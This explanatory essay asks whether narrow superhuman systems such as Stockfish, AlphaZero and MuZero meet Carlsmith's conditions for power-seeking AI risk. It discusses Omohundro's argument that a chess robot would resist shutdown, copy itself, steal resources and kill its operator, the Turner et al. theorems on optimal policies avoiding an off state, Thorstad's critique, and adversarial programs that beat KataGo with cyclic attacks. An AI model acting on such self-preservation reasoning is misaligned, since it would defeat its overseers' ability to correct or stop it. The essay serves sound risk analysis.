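# Narrow superhuman AI systems and the threshold for catastrophic risk

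## The risk threshold and the systems used to test it

A narrow AI system can perform only one task or a few similar tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. It is superhuman if it does that task better than every human. A general model, such as a large language model, performs many unrelated tasks. Most current worry about AI taking power away from people is about general models.

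Programs that beat world champions have existed since the 1990s. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, and Logistello, which Michael Buro wrote on his own, beat the world champion at the board game Othello 6–0. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts both matches and AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Chess programs that run on a phone now beat the strongest human players. In nearly thirty years, none of these programs has threatened anyone's control of anything outside the game it plays.

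Safety researchers mostly don't study narrow superhuman systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a meeting that May with participants from 13 countries, covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't explain why narrow superhuman systems have been so harmless. The explanation needs care because a well-known account of dangerous AI starts from machines that outperform the best humans, and chess engines did that long ago.

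### Three conditions for a dangerous system

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written by a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out an argument for existential risk from AI in six steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. First, by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Second, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars in total. Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential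 catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021, called the number highly unstable, and had raised it above 10 percent by May 2022.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at a high enough level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples of these power-granting tasks are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, as money does and winning a chess game mostly doesn't. A program that could choose a target network, find a flaw in its software, break in and cover its tracks, all better than the best human hackers, would seem to qualify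 even if it could do nothing else, since the definition requires only *some* set of power-granting tasks. Carlsmith says explicitly that he is not requiring human-level AI or superintelligence. The definition therefore doesn't exclude narrow systems, so they can serve as test cases.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. A world model is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions, and it may cover only a game board. Carlsmith's standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who buys a ticket and gets up early because she can foresee what would happen if she didn't. A thermostat also brings about a result reliably, but it doesn't count because it predicts nothing and compares no alternatives. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request hasn't planned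 in this sense unless it selected its output to promote an objective of its own. A system only has to do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. It need not plan all the time, have its objective written down as a formula, or act through a robot body.

To be strategically aware, a system must plan with a world model that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the real world. As a rough check, Carlsmith asks what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. A strategically aware system could answer these questions about as well as a person could, and would use the same knowledge when choosing what to do. A self-driving car plans a route and predicts the traffic around it, but Carlsmith doubts that its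 models are broad enough to answer such questions, and he says that AlphaGo is not strategically aware because its model is limited to the Go board. Strategic awareness is easy to confuse with situational awareness, the term that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses for a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in deployment. The two probably tend to arrive together, but a system could know that it was being trained and still understand poorly how power works.

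The three conditions play different roles in the argument. Advanced capability makes any power-seeking by a system worth taking seriously. Planning and strategic awareness give a reason to expect power-seeking, which is instrumental convergence. This is the claim that very different goals make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. It applies only to a system that works out what would serve its goal and whose model of the world includes power. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. A system without planning and strategic awareness can still do a lot of harm, as a failing reactor or a crashing plane does, but it won't work against the people who come to switch it off.

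### How firm the threshold is

The risk threshold is advanced capability, which a system has when it outperforms the best humans at some power-granting tasks and can, in Carlsmith's words, "~fully automate" them. Excelling at one step of a task is therefore not enough. A pocket calculator adds better than any accountant, for example, but it can't do the rest of an accountant's job. Much of the disagreement about particular narrow systems is about whether they do a whole job or only the part that used to be slow.

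Carlsmith also allows the system to consist of many smaller, interacting systems. Most narrow systems fall below the threshold on their own because it requires almost full automation, but several of them, suitably connected, might pass it together.

He acknowledges that the standard is imprecise, but accepts this because he thinks little in his argument depends on the details. He would favour a sharper threshold: the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The reference to "the best humans" is also a weakness in the standard. Outperforming the best individuals, even by a wide margin, does not imply outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best available technology, and organisations hold most of the power in the world.

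The standard also changes over time, because the power a skill confers depends on the society around it. Carlsmith expects this to shift a good deal as technology changes. The value of hacking, for example, depends on how an attack would fare against the defences of its own time, so better security lowers it. More automation raises it, because an AI system can take over an automated factory or power grid far more easily than one that needs human workers. A program could therefore cross the threshold, or fall back below it, even if its code stayed the same.

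Carlsmith's last caution, which matters most for drawing lessons from chess engines, is that he errs toward a condition that is necessary for risk rather than sufficient. He includes systems that might not be very threatening on their own or even in large numbers, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient. A harmless superhuman system is therefore not a counterexample to his view, since a necessary condition allows for harmless systems above the threshold. It could be a counterexample to the blunter claim that AI becomes dangerous as soon as it outperforms the best humans at power-granting tasks, but only if it had passed the threshold, because an engine below it provides no evidence about systems above it.

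### Narrow and superhuman

The terms "narrow" and "superhuman" need firmer definitions. The most convenient ones come from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. It proposes a scheme called "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which rates AI systems separately for performance and generality. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The ratings for narrow systems are listed below, with percentiles that refer to adults who have the relevant skill.

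| Level | Performance | Some narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

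AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and Stockfish is a freely available chess engine. Surprisingly, Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the two most famous systems to beat human champions, one level below the top, probably because both lost games to the champions they beat. This seems a little harsh on AlphaGo, since Plaat records that a later version defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. Morris and colleagues call their assignments approximate, and the difference between being better than 99 percent of skilled players and better than all of them matters little here.

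The ratings date from September 2023. At that time Morris and colleagues placed no general system above the lowest AI level, and that half of their table is now badly out of date. The narrow half has aged better, since an engine that no human could beat in 2023 has not become any easier to beat. (The fourth level was originally called "Virtuoso", and older discussions still use that name.)

Morris and colleagues differ in emphasis from Carlsmith on where the danger lies. They expect existential risks to emerge mostly at the top two levels of *general* AI, and think the risks from narrow AI, at every level of performance, probably stem more from what people do with it. Carlsmith defines his threshold by power and does not mention generality. The two views agree about a chess engine but differ over a system like the imagined hacking program, which is narrow but grants power. Both positions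 are judgements, since neither is based on a test of such a system.

The word "narrow" can mislead because it doesn't distinguish what a system can do from what it can learn to do. AlphaZero is the standard example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes applying one learning method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate copy of the program trained for each game. The method is fairly general, but people run the trained players, each of which is narrow.

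### How these systems learn

AlphaZero combines three techniques that are common in superhuman narrow systems, though not universal (Deep Blue used no neural network). One is the neural network, a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes the result on. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the network's output, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs improve. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so it can be hard to tell from the code what a trained network is doing.

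In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the results of its own actions. In Plaat's description, the agent acts, and its environment moves into a new state and returns a reward, which may be negative. The agent gradually improves its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Calling the program an agent does not imply that it plans, since a learned policy may be closer to a trained reflex.

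*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as reinforcement learning in which an agent plays against "copies or past versions" of itself. Its opponents therefore improve as it does, and it needs no expert games to imitate. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from random play, knowing only the rules of each game, and scored every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss. Within 24 hours they had a superhuman player in chess, shogi and Go. The approach depends on an environment that a computer can simulate with little computation and on an indisputable result, as in board games. Wars, elections and product launches offer neither, which is one reason to be careful about extrapolating from board games to power-granting tasks.

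### Four questions for each system

Four kinds of narrow system make useful test cases: chess and Go engines; agents that play video games, poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy; protein structure predictors; and trading algorithms. Four questions help check whether each kind meets Carlsmith's conditions.

1. Does its task grant power? The check is whether being the best in the world at this task would help with many different aims, or only with winning at the task itself. The answer may change over time, and it may depend on who owns the system.

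2. Does it automate the whole task or only a step? For this it helps to list what people still have to do before the system starts and after it finishes: choosing the problem, gathering the inputs, judging the output, acting on it. A long list means that the system falls short of advanced capability, however well it performs.

3. Does it plan? Performance can't settle this. Carlsmith thinks that people have a poor record when they argue that humans use some ability for a task and that an AI system doing the same task must therefore have it too. One has to look at how the system produces its output, and in particular at whether it predicts the results of different actions and chooses among them.

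4. Does its world model include people and power? A system may look many moves ahead inside a model that contains no owners, no off switch and no electricity bill. The question is what the model covers, and whether the system draws on that part of it when it decides what to do.

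## Chess and Go engines

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Strong engines usually combine a search, which works through possible continuations, with an evaluation, which estimates which player is better off in the positions the search reaches. Stockfish pairs a very fast search with a small evaluation that takes little computation, while AlphaZero searches far fewer positions and uses much more computation on each. Both play better than any human and look ahead before they move. This makes them good test cases for what happens when a system has superhuman skill and can plan, but models only a game.

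### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish chooses its moves using a procedure called minimax. Suppose White is to move. Stockfish goes through White's legal moves, Black's replies to each, White's answers to those, and so on, producing a branching tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches, with higher scores better for White, and then works backwards. Wherever White is to move it takes the highest score available, and wherever Black is to move it takes the lowest, on the assumption that Black also plays well. It then plays the move with the highest score.

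The tree soon becomes too large to search in full. With 30 legal moves in every position, a tree eight moves deep (four by each side) ends in about 656 billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts off branches that can't affect the result. Suppose the engine has established that White can get a score of at least 0.3 by moving a knight. It then looks at a bishop move and finds that one of Black's replies wins a piece, for a score of −3. The bishop move is now known to be worse than the knight move, even if Black has a still better reply, so the engine can skip the rest of Black's replies without changing its choice. If it always looks at the best moves first, pruning reduces the 656 billion final positions to about 1.6 million.

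Much of the skill in writing an engine therefore goes into guessing which moves to look at first. Silver and colleagues explain that the 2016 version of Stockfish does a shallow search and uses the results to order the moves for a deeper one. It also stores the positions it has analysed, since different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Scores are unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so it plays out the pending captures before scoring a position. Other shortcuts are less safe than alpha-beta. For example, the engine searches less deeply below moves that look unpromising, and it sometimes discards a good one. Programmers developed these rules over decades, and many of them apply only to chess.

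Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand, which added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. In August of that year, according to Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation*, the developers added a small neural network as an alternative. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", an idea that came from shogi programs. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position, such as which piece stands on which square. A typical move changes only a few of these, so the engine recalculates only the part of the network that depends on them. The developers trained the network on the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions, so one quick calculation can provide some of the information that would otherwise require a short search.

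The network takes longer to run than the old formula, and it slowed Stockfish from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. Its better scoring of positions more than made up for this. In 60,000 fast test games against the old version, Stockfish with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest.

Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten formula altogether. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a single network that its developers trained on hundreds of billions of positions. They took the scores for those positions from a network belonging to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's methods, so the two designs are less separate than they were.

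### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from self-play. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended that approach to chess and shogi.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move looks before any search, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search then refines both by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the record of every move that led there.

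At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability that the network gave the move. The number of earlier simulations that chose this move is n, and N is the number that chose any move from the same position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours exploration. A move can score well because earlier simulations through it reached positions with high values (a high Q), or because the network gave it a high probability and few simulations have tried it (a high P and a low n).

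For example, let Q run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with c = 1.5 and N = 100. Move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.4 and an n of 60. Its total is 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 10 / 61, or about 0.65. Move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.3 and an n of 10. Its total is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 11, or about 0.91. The other 30 simulations went to other moves. A has the better average, but the next simulation explores B because ten simulations provide little evidence about it. If B's average stays at 0.50 and no other move scores higher, B will get about 20 more simulations before A overtakes it. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move that received the most simulations.

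Self-play training uses the search to improve the network. During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. The share of simulations that each move received, written π, is usually a better guide than the network's initial probabilities, written p, because it takes account of what the search found. After each game the program also knows the result, z, and can compare it with the value that the network predicted, v. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this quantity:

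(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result, and the second is smallest when p matches π, so the network learns to predict what a search would recommend and who will win. A better network improves the next search, which provides better training data. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network.

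AlphaZero then played 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless and that its memory tables were far too small. DeepMind later ran 1,000 games under tournament conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish has improved a great deal since then and now beats Leela fairly consistently.

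Silver and colleagues suggest why such a slow search can work so well. A large network sometimes misjudges a position badly. The slow search averages the network's evaluations, so these errors tend to cancel out. Minimax instead passes extreme scores up the tree, so a single bad error can decide the move.

A network trained for chess can't play Go well, as Plaat points out. Researchers have since reused AlphaZero's method outside games, but each time they had to train a new system.

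### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero doesn't have to learn the rules of its game. Its search uses them to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a model that the program learns for itself. Their program, MuZero, has three learned parts:

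- One turns what the program observes, such as a board or the latest frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The last takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero searches in much the same way as AlphaZero, with a selection rule in which the exploration weight c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly as the search gets longer. Unlike AlphaZero, it uses its own model to predict every future position in its search tree. It receives a list of legal moves only for the actual position.

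MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041 percent on a scale where human testers get 100. In Go, MuZero's learned model of the game remained accurate enough for searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

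MuZero is relevant to strategic awareness because it learns its world model instead of having one programmed in. Its training doesn't encourage it to pick up general facts about its surroundings. Schrittwieser and colleagues require the hidden state only to help predict rewards, values and good moves. It doesn't have to match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to redraw the board. Modeling details that don't affect the score wastes capacity, so a learned world model can be just as narrow as a programmed one.

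### What the networks represent

An engine's code shows that its search looks ahead, but what happens inside the network is less obvious. MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the network's first suggestion. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. This could mean that it had memorised many good responses or learned to do some lookahead of its own.

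In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues reported signs that Leela's network looks ahead even without its search. They studied positions that have one clearly best line of play. In one experiment, they replaced the network's internal activity at a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position. This disrupted the network's choice of move unusually strongly when the square was the destination of a later move in the best line. They also trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read specific information from a network's activity, and it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. These results make it hard to argue that the network relies only on reflexes, but the experiments covered selected positions, so they don't establish that it always looks ahead or that it runs anything like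 a full tree search.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes for a different purpose in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They looked for human chess concepts, such as material balance and king safety, at different depths in AlphaZero's network and stages of its training. They found many of them, although AlphaZero had never trained on a human game. But a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Jenner and colleagues' replacement experiment is stronger evidence that the network uses the information, because it changed what the network did.

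Both studies tested only for chess knowledge, so neither could have found a concept of, say, the computer that the engine runs on. The engine probably has no such concept, though, because nothing in its training would have produced it.

### How far ahead of humans the engines are

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The system predicts a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

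E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Two players with equal ratings can each expect 0.5 points, and a player with a 200-point advantage can expect about 0.76. In November 2026 a leading engine list rated Stockfish at about 3650. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in May 2014. For Carlsen at his peak against Stockfish, D would be 768, so 10^(D/400) is about 83 and E is about 0.012 points per game, equivalent to one draw and 41 losses in 42 games.

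This calculation is only a rough illustration, because the two ratings come from separate pools. Elo ratings compare players who have faced each other or are linked through shared opponents. Engines and people mostly play among themselves, so almost no games connect the two pools. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would greatly change the prediction for Carlsen but none of the predictions for matches between engines. Even among engines, ratings depend heavily on the list. CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against each other, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. That rating is about 450 points higher than the figure for ordinary chess.

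Direct matches are better evidence, though they are now rare. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from an older engine in two of them and started the other two a pawn ahead. Stockfish won each pair by 1½ to ½. Stockfish has had fourteen major versions since, and its developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. The exact size of its lead is uncertain but clearly very large.

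### How weaker programs beat KataGo

An engine that is far stronger than its opponents on average can still lose to a particular one. KataGo is a free Go engine that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it.

The first adversary won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake. It hardly affected KataGo's normal play, with the modified version winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

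A second adversary found a more serious flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Go players call this a cyclic attack.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, and added more as online players discovered new variants. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But after researchers trained that adversary further, it could beat a network from May 2023 nearly half the time. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports attacks on later networks, which had received more than twice as much defensive training. In the table, a visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

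| KataGo network | Defence | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest in 2022 | None | No search | Early pass | 99.9% |
| Strongest in 2022 | Rule against early passing | No search | Cyclic | 100% |
| Strongest in 2022 | Rule against early passing | 4,096 | Cyclic | 95.7% |
| Strongest in 2022 | None | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% |
| May 2023 | Training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | Cyclic | 47% |
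| May 2024 | More training on cyclic positions | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |

The rows involve several adversaries, so they don't form a neat trend. Even so, search did not solve the problem. Without any search, the 2022 network is about as strong as one of the top 100 players in Europe. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans. At that setting, it still lost nearly every game to the cyclic adversary. More search doesn't help much if the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches.

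A human expert can reproduce the later attacks, so whether KataGo counts as "superhuman" depends on the definition. It would beat every human who plays normal Go, but it may lose to someone who knows the attacks. The networks of 2022 to 2024 were obviously superhuman in the usual sense of average strength, but not if the term requires beating any person who has prepared for this particular opponent.

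The distinction probably matters more for power-granting tasks than for Go. People defending themselves against a hostile AI strategist or hacker would have no reason to play a fair match, and would look for blind spots like KataGo's. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers could train their adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, while people facing a dangerous system might have no copy to practise on and few chances to try.

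### Engines and Carlsmith's conditions

Winning at chess or Go brings titles and some prize money, but little power outside the game. A famous engine may give its owner more influence. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, said in 2017 that the publicity around AlphaZero would strengthen Google's position in negotiations with governments. That influence would come from Google having built the program, and AlphaZero could not use it.

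The engines automate their whole task. People choose the opponent, provide the computer and start the game, but the engine then chooses its moves without help. Engines therefore miss Carlsmith's standard of advanced capability only because chess and Go are the wrong kind of task. Even a program that beat Stockfish as easily as Stockfish beats people would be no closer to the threshold.

Chess and Go engines also plan. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. He doesn't discuss Stockfish, but it should qualify too, since one of his examples of planning is searching over possible sequences of actions and evaluating them. An engine may have no lasting goals and calculate only when given a position, but his definition includes systems that plan only when given a task, and only to choose a single action. Treating Stockfish as a planner also helps predict its moves, because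 one can hardly do better than to look for the move that most helps it win.

The engines fall short on strategic awareness. Carlsmith's point that AlphaGo's model covers only the board is also literally true of AlphaZero. In chess, its network receives 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers that record the positions of the pieces now and over the last few moves, whose turn it is, castling rights, and counts of moves and repetitions. Its output covers 4,672 ways of moving a piece. The opponent appears only as the other set of pieces. No input could carry information about the network's owner, its hardware or an off switch, and the output could affect them only through a chess move.

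Stockfish manages its own clock, which gives it one small connection to the world outside the board. It plays better with more time. But a separate part of the program decides how long to spend on each move, and the search tree contains only chess moves, so Stockfish can't plan to get more time.

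## Why a chess engine does not resist being switched off

Chess engines plan ahead and play far better than any human, but they have never shown any sign of trying to stop people from turning them off. One of the best-known arguments in AI safety concludes that a chess-playing machine would do this. It starts from facts like these: Stockfish would play better on a faster computer, and it can't win a game if someone unplugs it halfway through. The argument has some merit, but it depends on an assumption that real engines don't satisfy.

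### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a March 2008 talk, available as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applied this to a chess robot. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

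*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a fuller version of this argument. It describes a chess robot whose utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises its score will act to stay plugged in. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist is better still, because the utility function doesn't penalise murder. More computing power would also raise the score, as would money for chess books and tutors, so the robot has reasons to hack computers and rob banks. It would also resist an update that made it play checkers as well, since that would leave less time for chess.

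*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument about self-protection to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while turned off, then you should try to stay on. This doesn't assume that a chess robot fears death or enjoys power. Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument easily, and he is plainly exasperated with the adults who don't. But he thinks people can build safe autonomous systems if they choose the goals carefully, and he had seen no evidence that this was extremely hard.

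The short version also makes a gap in the argument easier to see. "Should" describes what would serve the machine's goal, but to act on it, the machine has to represent being turned off, connect that with its chess results, and have some available action that affects whether it is turned off. Omohundro builds these conditions into his definition of an intelligent system, which pursues its goal by taking actions "in the world", and his imagined robot fits that definition. But he also told his audience that the argument covered every system they had discussed at the conference, once it became powerful enough, and that claim is much easier to dispute.

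### The reply from Utrecht

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post by Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, disputes the claim that a chess program would resist being switched off. The post first questions whether programs have goals at all, since it is people who want the program to win, but it puts little weight on this point and accepts that talk of a program's goals can be useful. Its main objection is about the search space, meaning all the options that a program can consider. People define a chess program's goal within the space of chess moves, and the goal has no meaning outside it. More computing power lets the program examine more of that space, but the program will never find the option of attacking its operator because the space doesn't contain it.

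The post concedes Omohundro's point for programs whose search space includes actions outside chess. Such a program could be expected to find the tactics he describes. For example, if people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it may well kill its opponent.

The post dismisses this case as begging the question, but it is the one Omohundro had in mind. His robot can guard its plug and rob banks, while the program in the post can only move chess pieces. Each side is probably right about its own machine, so the remaining question is which real systems resemble each one. The post assumes that people always define the search space. That is true of Stockfish, whose programmers wrote in the rules of chess. It is less clearly true of a program that learns its own model, and we can infer little from it about a program that can type any command into a computer.

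### A small case with an off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the mathematics to describe the role of the off switch exactly. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to a given next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. In the version most relevant to shutdown, only the average reward over an unlimited future counts, so a policy's value depends on where the agent ends up. Being switched off is represented by a state that the agent can never leave.

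Suppose that a program has two actions. One leads to "off". The other keeps the program running and lets it choose among three end states, A, B and C, where it can then remain. To represent complete ignorance about the program's goal, let all four end states draw their rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Staying on is optimal whenever the best of A, B and C has a higher reward than "off":

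P(staying on is optimal) = P(max(A, B, C) > off) = 3/4

Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the program can reach three of them only by staying on, so the probability that staying on is best is 3/4. With n states that require staying on, the probability is n / (n + 1), or 99 percent when n is 99. Although the set-up contains no reward for survival, staying on is usually best because most of the states require it.

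The theorem doesn't need random rewards. If any four different numbers, say 0, 1, 2 and 5, are assigned to the four states in all 24 possible orders, "off" gets the 5 in six of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour that action as favour the other. They prove that if an agent can reach several states in which it could stay for good, policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular one of them. An agent that enters "off" stays there, so these policies tend to avoid it.

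Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best result the agent can achieve from it, averaged over possible reward functions. If the rewards in the small case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the program's power is 1/2 once it is off, the average of a single draw, and 3/4 while it is running, the average of the best of three draws. Staying on therefore keeps more power, and it is also usually optimal.

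They also apply the result to Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state. For most reward functions, including many unlike the game's real scoring, the best policy avoids immediate capture. But the theorem doesn't apply to unplugging the console, because that is not a state of the game, as "game over" is.

The same is true of a chess engine and its off switch. Without "off", the program in the small case chooses only among A, B and C. A reward function now assigns three numbers, and none of their six possible orders ranks running above "off", because "off" has no reward and no action leads to it. A preference for staying on is therefore impossible, not just unlikely. Someone can still turn off the computer, but that happens outside the problem the program is solving, so getting better at the problem would not make the program more likely to resist.

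However, a program can learn to avoid something without having an explicit model of it. Suppose engineers trained a program in a setting where people sometimes shut it down mid-task, which reduced its reward, and where some of its actions made shutdown less likely. Training could then reinforce those actions. AlphaZero's training included nothing like this, because no move in any of its games affected the computer.

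### Power on the board

Chess engines constantly seek power within the game. Extra material (having more or better pieces than the opponent) helps with almost any plan in chess, as money does with plans elsewhere. Mobility, the number of squares the pieces can reach, helps in the same way. Stockfish's programmers originally set the value of material by hand, while AlphaZero learned it through self-play.

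Engines use this power only as a means. An engine will give up its queen if the search finds a forced checkmate. In a lost position, it may try to get rid of its last movable pieces, because a player who has no legal move and isn't in check gets a draw. It also defends its king, whose capture would end the game, about as single-mindedly as Omohundro's robot would defend its plug. His account describes engines' behaviour quite well if "the world" is limited to the chessboard.

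### What the theorem can't show

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to drawing conclusions about real AI systems from results of this kind. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he separates three claims: that power might help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent might pursue power, and that it might pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A proof that agents tend to keep their options open falls far short of showing that they would disempower anyone.

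He also doubts that we can learn much about behaviour by counting reward functions. As an example, he replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large group of connected states. An agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of counting shows that most reward functions favour entering it.

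In the small case, the result depends heavily on how the states are described. If we replace "off" with five Dreamland states, each with an independent reward, staying out of Dreamland is optimal only if the highest of the eight rewards falls on A, B or C. The probability therefore drops from 3/4 to 3/8, even though the program is as useless in Dreamland as it was when off. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the five states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it requires giving up the idea that counting states can predict behaviour. The alternative is to accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy way to make them safe.

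A further problem is that designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would rank something above helping, but that doesn't give us reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. But they still expect their main conclusions to generalise, and conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad is right that this goes well beyond what they proved.

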